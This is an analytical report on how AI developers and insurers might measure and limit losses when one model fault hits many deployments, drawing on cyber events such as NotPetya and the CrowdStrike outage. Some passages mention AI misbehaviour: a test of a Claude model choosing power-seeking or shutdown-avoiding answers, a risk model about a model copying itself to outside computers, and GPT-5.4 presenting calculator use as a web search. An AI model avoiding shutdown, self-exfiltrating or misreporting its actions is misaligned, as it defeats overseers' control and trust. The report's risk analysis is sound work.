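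In an invented test of 1,000 requests, the one-in-100 request has a score of −2 (a p of 0.06 percent) and the one-in-1,000 request has a score of −1.5 (1.1 percent). Each tenfold increase in requests adds 0.5, so the one-in-100,000 request should have a score of −0.5, or a p of 19 percent. The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the test results. If the one-in-1,000 request had a p of 0.7 percent instead of 1.1, the forecast would be 11 percent instead of 19.

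Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72 percent came that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the misses were small in absolute terms. But even a tenfold error could turn an expected loss of $10 million into $1 million or $100 million.

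Another of their experiments is closer to a developer's register. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a Claude model different personalities and different jobs, in sales or medicine for example. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a bad action, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. The method predicted the highest probability of a bad answer with an average error of 5 percentage points, or 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. Each system prompt can stand for a deployer, so a developer might use this method to estimate how many of its deployments a defect would affect. However, choosing a bad action in a multiple-choice question is very different from taking it.

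The forecasts depend on requests after release resembling those in the test. But attackers change their requests when they find out what works, and customers find new uses for a better model. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular model receives billions of requests a day.

Their method needs an accurate p for each test request, and sampling thousands of answers takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, they used a substitute, such as the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate p itself with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling needs. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer to correct for the alteration. If half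 of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those, the original's probability of giving a harmful answer is half of one in 5,000, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single attempt can miss. The most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was harmful for 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request mattered even more. Another model, Phi-4, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but one rewording raised the chance to 19 percent. A deployer's own prompt could presumably shift the odds as much, so an average rate across all deployments might be far from the rate in any of them.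 The study tested only small models that answer a single message without reasoning first, and it used another AI model to judge the answers.

Other researchers are working on the same problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics, although Angell and colleagues note that its experiments concern the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to grade estimates of very small probabilities, and the grading can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Developers could use this because underestimating harm is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

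OpenAI forecasts the effects of an update by replaying past conversations with the new model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. OpenAI removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write another, and counts how often unwanted behaviour appears. After release, it compares the forecast with what happened. The median error was a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed substantially, the method was much better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether it would rise or fall.

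The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is less encouraging. It compares the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours but no better on average. Its worst forecast was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

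OpenAI also says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 5,000 times a day. The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the Codex coding tool and all traffic from businesses that build on OpenAI's models, which would make up most of a register of deployments. A separate test on 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding agents suggests the method can work for agents if another model imitates their tools convincingly.

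All these methods estimate how often a given model misbehaves on a given mix of requests, but not how much the misbehaviour costs. A developer would still have to combine the rates with its register and add scenarios for causes that no test of the model can reveal, such as an overloaded server or a court ruling.

### Probable maximum loss for software vendors

Gomes proposes that software vendors calculate a probable maximum loss, and suggests three shocks that could strike all their customers together:

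- A drop in a model's quality makes every task consume more computing.
- An exploit spreads through connected tools and multiplies their use.
- A vendor that has promised to pay for fraud its identity checks fail to catch has to pay on all its contracts because of one fault in its model.

Only the last of these involves losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

The vendor would start with a range of possible costs for each customer. It would then link these costs with a copula, a mathematical function that controls how often customers' extreme costs occur together. Finally, it would simulate many months and estimate the probable maximum loss from the worst of them.

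It is hard to decide how strong to make the link between customers. Gomes acknowledges that there are no historical loss data on AI catastrophes, and recommends estimating the link from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases instead. The paper's simulations treat customers as independent. In one of them, 10,000 heavy users without a usage cap cost the vendor $7.6 million in an average week, and an average of only $7.9 million in the worst 1 percent of weeks. A shock that doubled everybody's use would add another $7.6 million, so the omitted link matters far more than anything the simulation includes.

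### Ways to reduce the loss

A developer that finds a scenario over its limit has several levers. They work against different common causes.

| Lever | Can limit | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Bad updates, defects that appear quickly | Defects that appear later, new attacks, legal rulings |
| Several versions in service | Bad updates, withdrawn models, defects in one version | Weaknesses that all versions share, faults in shared computers |
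| Permission caps | Harmful actions, whatever the cause | Outages, bad advice, withdrawn models |
| Rate limits | Repeated harmful actions, mass attacks | A single large mistake, outages |
| Rollback | Bad updates, some serving faults | Harm already done, defects in the older version |
| Contract terms | The developer's share of the cost, sudden withdrawals | The fault itself |

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of deployers, waits, and releases it more widely if nothing goes wrong. The first group has to include some of the deployments that could do the most harm, because deployers who only use the model to draft emails will never reveal a fault in how it handles payments. Somebody also has to recognise the problem, which OpenAI failed to do when it tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group.

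If a developer keeps several versions in service, a fault in one doesn't affect customers on the others. The developer could, for example, limit any one version to 40 percent of its deployments that move money. But models from the same developer tend to share errors, and old versions may have weaknesses that the new one fixed. Nagaraj and Lee find that variety can slow the spread of an attack between agents, but that only prevention or a real cut in what the agents share reduces the minimum size of their worst losses. Using two versions built from the same base model might do little to cut what the agents share.

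A permission cap restricts what a model can do, for example by allowing it to make only payments below $1,000 or to write only drafts that an employee must send. It works equally well whether the harmful action comes from a defect, an update, a corrupted answer or an attacker. The cap has to be in software outside the model, since a faulty model may not follow its instructions. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of detection can replace prevention if harm is irreversible, assuming a reviewer cannot step in before the action takes effect. A cap prevents the harm by making the action impossible. Its main drawbacks are that it makes the model less useful and that the deployer usually controls the software, so the developer may have to require the cap by contract.

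Rate limits restrict how much a customer can do in an hour or a week. In Gomes's simulation, a weekly cap of $1,000 per user reduced the vendor's average cost from $7.6 million to $5.4 million, but it stopped 24 percent of users before the week was over. A $5,000 cap affected 0.6 percent of users and saved only about $0.2 million. A limit on each account can fail completely against a failure mode that many deployers share, because a thousand deployers may each make one bad payment without exceeding the limit. A developer could add a limit on the total number of payments across all accounts, but this would also interrupt customers whose models were working properly.

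A rollback returns all users to an earlier version. The damage depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed and how quickly the developer can reverse it. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o. A rollback cannot recover a payment already made or a leaked file, and it does not help if the earlier version has the same defect.

A developer's contracts can require deployers to report the permissions they give a model, keep a person in charge of certain decisions, and accept an emergency suspension. The developer can also promise notice before it withdraws a model, and limit its liability to deployers. Like an insurer's cap on wind damage, that limit only changes who pays for a loss, and it may not bind a third party harmed by the model.

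### A $60 million fault

A hypothetical developer has 20,000 deployers. Sixty percent of them (12,000) run a version of its model with a fault that makes it pay forged invoices, and 10 percent of those (1,200) let the model move money. Each of the 1,200 loses $50,000, for a total of $60 million.

Suppose the developer had released the version in stages, starting with 5 percent of the 12,000 deployers. If these 600 were a fair sample, 60 of them would let the model move money. If the developer caught the fault at this stage, the loss would be at most $3 million.

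The developer might not catch it. If each deployer that lets the model move money has only a 2 percent chance of receiving a forged invoice during a one-week stage, there is a 30 percent chance that none of the 60 receives one. The developer would then see no problem that week and extend the release to everyone. If the early group consists of cautious customers and only 12 of them let the model move money, the chance that none receives a forged invoice rises to 78 percent.

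From then on, the staged release gives no protection. If the fault struck at random, about 24 of the 1,200 deployers would lose a total of $1.2 million in the following week, which would provide some warning. But an attacker who had found the fault could wait until the release was complete and send forged invoices to all 1,200 on the same day. Other measures could still reduce that loss.

| In place when the late fault strikes | Loss |
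|---|---|
| Staged release only | $60m |
| Half of the 1,200 on a version without the fault | $30m |
| Rollback after a quarter of the losses | $15m |
| Cap of $10,000 per deployer | $12m |
| Both the cap and the second version | $6m |

If the developer had set a limit of $25 million for any one scenario, it would have known before the release that $60 million was too much. It could have met the limit by letting only 500 deployers move money with the new version, or by capping the loss at $20,000 for each of the 1,200 deployers, for a total of $24 million. The developer should not assume that the staged release reduces the loss in this scenario, because it does not protect against the faults that cost the most.

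### What developers and banks do now

In 2011, American regulators told banks to assess the risk from their models in aggregate as well as individually, since several models can depend on the same data or assumptions and go wrong together. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this routine for AI agents, with an inventory, independent validation, continuous monitoring and a step that adds up the risk from a shared model. This guidance is useful for adding up risk, but it concerns models that a bank uses itself, so the bank is in the position of a deployer.

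Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, mostly sets thresholds for what a model can do, such as help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. One threshold is closer to exposure management because it also depends on how people use the model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. None of the thresholds limits total harm across customers.

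Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models. The August 2026 report comes closest to giving a total. According to a forum post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it defines an expected total of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) by two models. Anthropic divides this total by how the misalignment arises and by whether the harm follows one of eight pathways, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. It then breaks most of the risk into probabilities, which it multiplies together.

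This resembles an insurer's calculation, but as the post describes it, the factors get ratings such as "low" and "very low", and there is no total in money or lives and no cap. The sum covers only catastrophes, so it would leave out 1,200 fraudulent payments. It also groups harm by what the model does, so a developer could not use it to find out which customers share a weakness.

Developers may keep better accounts internally, but outsiders would find it hard to check them. Anthropic redacts some sensitive details from its published Risk Reports, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see the records of real use that the best forecasts depend on.

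## What do cyberattacks and software outages show about man-made accumulation?

Cyber insurers must work out which of their customers depend on the same software, and what one fault or attack could cost across all of them. Cyber risk is more like an AI developer's risk than hurricane risk is, because people cause it and shared software spreads it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, describes an AI vendor as a single point of failure for every customer that uses its models. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that other analysts at the firm have argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that cyber catastrophe models usually deal with. They still expect AI to make cyber events more frequent and more severe.

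### NotPetya and the property insurers

In June 2017, attackers planted malicious software in the systems of a Ukrainian accounting software company. The attack, now known as NotPetya, spread to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. At Merck, an American drug company, it infected about 10,000 computers in 90 seconds, 20,000 in five minutes and 40,000 in the end, according to *Reliance on war exclusion clause after cyberattack fails*, an article by the law firm Stibbe.

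Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* puts NotPetya's economic damage at $10 billion and the insured loss at more than $3 billion. About 85 percent of the insured loss fell on property policies that did not expressly cover cyberattacks, mainly because they paid for lost business as well as damage. Insurers call this hidden exposure "silent cyber". Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* attributes about $2 billion of the insured loss to Merck, with only $250 million of that from its cyber policy. The $2 billion figure may be somewhat too high, since Merck put its total damage at about $1.4 billion. Insurers also received small claims under professional liability policies and even kidnap and ransom policies.

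Merck's property policies covered the destruction of computer data and software, so they were not entirely silent about cyber risk. But Insurance Journal (2019) reported that most of Merck's 30 insurers and reinsurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. The New Jersey courts rejected that argument, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

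A property insurer with excellent records could still have missed this exposure. An "all risks" policy covers any cause of damage it does not exclude, so the insurer would have known how much it could owe Merck. But it looked for accumulations on a map, where factories on different continents seem far apart, and the map did not show that they shared a computer network.

In November 2016, seven months before NotPetya, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority warned insurers about silent cyber exposure in "all risks" and liability policies. It surveyed them again in May 2018, nearly a year after the attack. *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019) reported that insurers' estimates of this exposure in property and some other lines ranged from zero to the full policy limits. Some insurers sold different policies, but Sweeney thought much of the spread came from different perceptions of the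 risk. Most insurers were also confident that their reinsurance would pay after a large attack, but they did not always have enough evidence for this.

Lloyd's then made its syndicates remove the ambiguity. Dunn (2019), in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, announced that syndicates would have to state explicitly in every policy whether it covered losses from cyber events, including accidents. The rule applied to property damage policies from January 2020. Lloyd's extended it to other kinds in stages and completed the last stage in July 2021 (Lloyd's, 2022). Where local law prevented an insurer from changing a policy's wording, the insurer had to assume, when managing its exposure, that the policy covered cyber losses.

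The rule made it possible to count the exposure, but it did not reduce the damage an attack could do. If an insurer responds by excluding cyberattacks, the customer has to buy separate cover or bear the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that insurers now face a similar question about older policies that do not mention AI.

Insurers withstood NotPetya largely because of how the losses happened to be distributed. More than 20 insurers shared Merck's property policy, so none of them had to pay the whole claim. Two companies' claims made up over 80 percent of the insured loss, and Verisk compares the rest to a particularly bad hailstorm in one American state. Other victims had little or no cover. A separate Verisk report notes that Maersk, the shipping company, and FedEx had large losses and no cyber insurance. FedEx lost about $1 billion, which would have raised the insured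 total by more than 30 percent if it had been insured. WannaCry, an attack the month before NotPetya, did $4 billion of economic damage but cost insurers only $50 million to $60 million.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent out a small update to help Falcon recognise new threats, according to Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024). CrowdStrike's own investigation later found that the update required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have accessed. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

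CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had by then disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes were not affected. Many of the disabled machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights.

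CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and cautious customers could stay a version or two behind. But it sent the frequent small updates to everyone at once, so machines on older versions crashed too. Anyone relying on a list of which customers ran which version would therefore have underestimated how many machines could crash together. The earlier tests had missed the fault because they never made Falcon look for the 21st item.

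After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would also release these small updates in stages, and it gave customers more control over when they receive them. Guy Carpenter points out that delaying a security update leaves computers open for longer to the attacks it would have stopped. A developer that has to fix a weakness attackers are already using faces the same choice between speed and caution.

Several firms estimated the losses within about two weeks.

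| Firm | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300m to $1bn | Insured losses |
| CyberCube | $400m to $1.5bn | Insured losses, including CrowdStrike's own insurance |
| Parametrix | $540m to $1.08bn | Insured losses of Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1bn to $3bn | Economic losses |
| Parametrix | $5.4bn | Direct economic losses of Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |

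The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* discusses figures from Parametrix, which imply that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of the companies' losses. Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, compared with $0.86 billion for airlines. Even the highest estimate of the insured loss was under a tenth of the $15.8 billion in premiums that cyber insurers collected that year.

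Policy terms kept the insured loss down. Many cyber policies pay for lost business only if an outage outlasts a waiting period, typically 4 to 12 hours. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) says 90 percent of the affected systems were working again within 12 hours. Some policies covered interruptions only if an attacker had caused them. The outage also led to few of the investigation and recovery costs that follow an attack, because nobody had stolen or encrypted any data.

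A waiting period protects an insurer well against short outages but much less against long ones. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who each lose $50,000 an hour during an outage, and it pays only for losses after the first eight hours. An outage that hits all of them would cost the insurer nothing if it lasted seven hours and $100 million if it lasted ten.

Insurers had only partly counted this kind of exposure. Some could use commercial tools to look up which customers depended on CrowdStrike. But some cyber catastrophe models covered only malicious events, and the others included accidental outages that were not directly comparable to the CrowdStrike outage. PERILS (2024) and the insurers' organisation CyberAcuView added accidental events to their US index of cyber losses only from October 1, more than two months after the outage.

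Artemis reported that the head of one insurer, Coalition, gave some of the credit to policies designed to avoid large accumulations. That is a fair point about the waiting periods, though an insurer's chief executive has an interest in making it. Losses also varied between insurers. Claims Journal reported that an insurer of very large companies would lose far more relative to its premiums than an insurer of small ones. Two insurers with equally good terms could therefore have had very different results from the same update.

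### Did its contracts save CrowdStrike?

CrowdStrike survived a faulty update that reached a large share of its customers at once, possibly because its contracts limited what it owed them. The update may have reached so many because the company had done little to limit how many customers a bad update could affect.

The figures fit the first half of this explanation. Delta said the outage had cost it $500 million, while a lawyer for CrowdStrike put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). A lawyer told Security Management that most cybersecurity vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind, so a customer who wins in court may spend more on the case than it recovers. CrowdStrike also gave its customers about $60 million in credits, roughly 1 percent of what Parametrix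 estimated the outage had cost Fortune 500 companies alone.

CrowdStrike had about $4 billion in cash at the time. It could have paid Delta's whole claim, but not the $5.4 billion that Fortune 500 companies lost, let alone the losses of its smaller customers as well. If the law had made it compensate everybody in full, it might well have gone bankrupt.

Other things besides its contracts helped CrowdStrike. It found the fault quickly, most customers never sued, and nearly all of them kept paying for the product. It also had liability insurance. CyberCube's estimates with and without CrowdStrike's own policies differ by about $30 million at the low end and $100 million at the high end, which suggests CyberCube thought those policies might pay about that much. A payment of that size would help CrowdStrike, but it would be far less than the harm the outage caused.

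The CrowdStrike outage also fits the second half of the explanation fairly well. CrowdStrike released one kind of update in stages, but not another kind that could crash the same machines. It may have estimated the possible damage internally, but no limit stopped the faulty update from reaching millions of computers in just over an hour.

The contractual protection has not been fully tested. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Courts often refuse to enforce a liability cap that protects a grossly negligent company. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge threw out part of Delta's fraud claims and that Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. Transportation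 Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents the ruling as a sign that the cap will apply. But the judge decided only whether the case could go ahead, under a standard that makes early dismissal difficult.

Air passengers stranded by the outage had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no contractual cap on liability applied when they sued it in Texas. A federal judge dismissed their case because a law bars many state claims about airline services, and an appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), upheld the dismissal in May. That law would not protect a developer whose model had, for example, given patients the wrong dose of a drug.

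### Three models of the same policies

A fair comparison of cyber catastrophe models requires running them on the same policies. Guy Carpenter ran the three models with the longest track record on a single portfolio representing the whole world market, with $16.6 billion in annual premiums. It built the portfolio from its database of 8.5 million cyber policies and adjusted the models' settings so that they covered the same things.

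| Model | Once-in-50-years loss | Once-in-200-years loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9bn | $45.6bn |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3bn | $24.1bn |
| Moody's | $6.7bn | $20.1bn |

The highest of the three models' estimates is 3.7 times the lowest for a once-in-50-years loss and 2.3 times for a once-in-200-years loss. In CyberCube's model, the industry loses more than $24.9 billion about once in 50 years. In the other two models, a loss that large occurs less than once in 200 years.

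An insurer with 1 percent of this portfolio and $300 million to pay for a catastrophe would pass a once-in-200-years test under two of the models, which put its loss at $201 million and $241 million. It would fail under CyberCube's, which puts the loss at $456 million. The insurer could choose the model that lets it sell more policies, and there is no history of large losses to check that choice against.

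The models' estimates are closest for the kinds of event that have happened most often. They are fairly close for data theft, which has happened many times, but differ much more for a long outage at a major cloud company, which has no real precedent. CyberCube's model estimates that the worst cloud outages would cost about as much as the worst malware attacks, while Moody's gives the outages the lowest losses of the three. A failure that reaches most users of one AI model would be more like a cloud outage than data theft.

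More work has not brought the estimates closer together. In Guy Carpenter's 2023 study, estimates of the once-in-200-years loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. The highest was 2.1 times the lowest, a slightly smaller ratio than in the newer study. Insurance Insider ILS reported in 2024 that the models were not necessarily converging. Guidewire sells a cyber model, but its *2025 Cyber Market Unveiled* concedes that insurers do not fully trust any of them.

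Sweeney found that insurers' own loss estimates for the same kinds of stress also differed widely and could reach several times their annual cyber premiums. After the regulator's later stress test, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2020) said the whole industry needed to improve its modelling of cyber risk.

### Checking the models against real events

A model that covered only cyber policies could have predicted the NotPetya attack perfectly and still missed at least 85 percent of the insured loss, because that share fell under other types of policy.

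The CrowdStrike outage partly tested the vendors' models. Guy Carpenter estimated a loss of $300 million to $1 billion by taking the most similar events in those models and adjusting them for the length of the outage, the number of machines that ran Falcon, and the absence of an attacker. By then everybody knew which company had failed and how long the repairs were taking, so the exercise tested how well a model can turn a known event into a loss, but it could not show whether the model had the right frequency for such events. Even with that information, CyberCube's highest estimate was almost four times its lowest.

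The frequency of cyber events is especially hard to estimate because it keeps changing. Verisk lists twelve cyber events between 1999 and 2017 that each caused at least $500 million in economic damage. Nine came in the six years from 1999 to 2004, one in the next twelve years, and two in 2017. An analyst in 2004 would have predicted three such events every two years, an analyst in 2016 might have predicted one a decade, and both would soon have been wrong. The damage figures are rough, and some of the early ones look implausibly high, but the uneven timing does not depend on them.

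The number of organisations affected is also a poor predictor of insurers' losses. Guy Carpenter lists an attack on MOVEit, a program for transferring files, that affected about 2,620 organisations and cost insurers an estimated $500 million. An attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, affected about 63,000 organisations but cost insurers about $50 million. An insurer that ranked shared suppliers by the number of customers using them would have put these two in the wrong order.

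### Have cyber insurers gone bankrupt?

No insurer is widely known to have become insolvent because one cyber event hit too many of its policies. AM Best also did not name cyber events among the main causes in its latest count of American insurer impairments, although it gave a cause for only about a quarter of them.

This good record is weak evidence of how well cyber insurers manage exposure, because they have not yet faced a real catastrophe. Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index* reports that CyberAcuView, the insurers' data organisation, recorded no event between 2019 and 2023 that cost the industry more than $500 million. The CrowdStrike outage may have cost more, but Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) quotes CyberCube as saying it did "not come close" to the destruction against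 which leading insurers hold capital. Beazley, a large cyber insurer, did not change its profit forecast after the outage.

Modelled catastrophes are much larger. Guy Carpenter's *2025 US Cyber Industry Exposure Database and Loss Curve* (2025) includes one that would cost American insurers $9.9 billion, slightly more than a year's cyber premiums and at least two and a half times NotPetya's insured loss in 2025 terms. Smaller events could also add up. Guy Carpenter counted five between May 2023 and August 2024, including MOVEit and CrowdStrike, and estimated that together they could cost the industry over 10 percent of its annual premiums if they occurred in the same reinsurance period.

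### Attackers look for accumulations too

Attackers may look for the supplier with the most customers, whereas a hurricane's path does not depend on where the most houses are. Guy Carpenter says that ransomware groups, which demand money to restore a victim's data or keep it private, have increasingly targeted widely used suppliers because they have learned how much they can profit from the effects on those suppliers' customers. Past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks, because a growing accumulation makes an attack more attractive as well as more expensive. Better defences can also push attackers towards other methods. As companies became better at restoring their files, attackers turned to stealing data and threatening to publish it.

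Exposure management has worked for cyber insurers mainly where they do not have to predict what attackers will do. They can identify which suppliers their customers share, write down what each policy covers, and limit what they pay for each outage. These steps probably reduced their losses from the CrowdStrike outage, and a developer could take similar steps without knowing how its model will fail. No one has yet shown that cyber-risk models can estimate how much capital an insurer needs for a once-in-200-years attack. A developer with even less history should expect its estimate of its own probable maximum loss to be at least as uncertain.

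The quiet years may be making cyber insurers less careful. Cyber reinsurance prices fell 32 percent at the January 2026 renewals, the steepest drop on record, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. They fell mainly because reinsurers had more capital to offer than insurers wanted to buy. Yet modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re suggested that one malware attack could cost as much as a year of cyber premiums worldwide. Florida insurers' exposure also grew during two quiet decades before Hurricane Andrew.

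## Can a developer pass its accumulated exposure to insurers?

An insurer that covers too many houses on one coast can pay a reinsurer to take part of the loss from a hurricane. For a developer with too many deployments of one model, the nearest equivalent is liability insurance against a failure common to those deployments. But insurers sell only small amounts of liability insurance for AI, and many refuse to cover a fault that affects a large number of businesses at once.

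### How insurers limit their AI losses

The simplest way for an insurer to avoid AI losses is to exclude them from its policies. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them do this for business customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which summarises a Financial Times report. WR Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI was a minor part of the product. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions but wanted them available.

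Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to their general liability policies. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed, and that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from older policies that do not mention AI. Businesses that rely on those policies could lose their cover at the next renewal.

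A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but their limits are low. The highest is $50 million, and Trout and colleagues think the largest businesses will need ten to a hundred times as much. Some insurers add a little AI cover to an ordinary policy. QBE, for example, pays fines under the European Union's AI Act up to 2.5 percent of the policy's limit, or $250,000 on a $10 million policy.

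Chubb's approach matters most for accumulated exposure because it covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause widespread losses at the same time. A policy of this kind might pay if one airline sets up its chatbot badly and the chatbot invents a discount, but probably not if a fault in the underlying model makes a thousand companies' chatbots do the same.

Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, has said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once. Those thousand losses would also total $500 million if each were $500,000, but they would total $10 billion if each were $10 million. An insurer that covers one company knows the most it can lose, because the policy has a limit. Its total loss from an upstream failure depends on how many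 of its customers use the faulty model, and few insurers know that.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of upstream models for now. The deployer would then have to bear the loss or try to recover it from the developer. A developer might like to pass its accumulated exposure to insurers, but insurers are trying to leave it with the developer and its customers.

### 55 threats and 26 insurance products

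For *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, such as hallucination and poisoned training data, with 26 insurance items. These were 14 AI insurance products, six older kinds of policy, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently judged what the public materials for each item implied about each threat, a total of 1,430 combinations. They found a position in only 461. Of those, 243 were claims of coverage, 91 were exclusions, and 127 were unclear.

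One of the 55 threats was that many businesses depend on the same few model providers. None of the products covered the exposure that accumulates across an insurer's clients as a result. A product that did would pay the insurer when one provider's failure led many of those clients to claim, much as reinsurance pays after a hurricane. It was unclear whether three of the items, including standard cyber insurance, would cover a single customer's own loss from such a failure.

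Leung and colleagues coded public statements, not contracts. They counted a threat as covered if a web page named it, even though the contract might contain conditions that would defeat most claims. They therefore describe the number of covered combinations as an upper bound. The finding of no cover for accumulation is more reliable than that number, because insurers are more likely to exaggerate their cover in advertising than to hide it. However, a reinsurer, or an insurer of one of the large developers, could have agreed to such cover privately.

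Cover for accumulation may be missing because of its price. Suppose 1,000 businesses each want $1 million of insurance against a failure with a 1 percent chance of happening in a year. The expected cost is $10 million a year, or $10,000 per business, whether they fail separately or together.

| | Separate failures | One common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per business | $10,000 | $10,000 |
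| Capital the insurer needs | About $20m | About $1bn |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 10 percent, per business | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Premium per business, before expenses | $12,000 | $110,000 |

Few businesses would pay $110,000 a year for $1 million of cover against a failure expected once a century. An insurer could lower the price by holding less capital, but then it might go bankrupt when the failure happened. Reinsurers can charge much less for hurricane cover because they also insure against earthquakes in Japan and floods in Germany, and can use the same capital for all of them. They could do this with AI failures too if they kept their AI business small, which may be one reason limits on AI cover are so low today.

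### Is the accumulation still small?

In a paper that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company led and published in July 2026, Trout and colleagues describe accumulation from AI as "currently low or manageable through exclusions", though they expect this to change quickly.

Several of the sources of accumulation it lists lie outside any one developer's model:

- Three cloud companies provide about 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents use.
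- Many businesses use the same applications. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with it.
- Attackers might find a weakness that nearly all AI agents share, such as one in the protocol that connects them to other software.
- Agents from different companies might react to one another and make a small mistake much worse, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes.

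A developer could not find the last two by studying its own customers, and either could strike its competitors at the same time.

Trout and colleagues give good reasons to think the danger is still limited. Most deployments have a narrow purpose, and attacks that could spread between agents have so far appeared only in demonstrations. Developers fix known weaknesses quickly and offer several families of models that fail in different ways. Most companies that build AI applications also have a second provider ready. But a second provider helps mainly with outages, because a company that does not know its model is giving wrong answers has no reason to switch. And if insurers can manage the accumulation only by excluding it, somebody else still bears the loss.

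The paper also calls for quantified catastrophe scenarios. Each would define the event, explain how losses spread from one business to another, and estimate the probable maximum loss and the capital an insurer would use up. This requires information that Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks systematically, such as the share of agents that depend on the same providers and tools. A developer with a register of deployments could supply some of it. The US Federal Insurance Office already asks insurers every year to model a particular terrorist attack, and could help by choosing one that involves AI.

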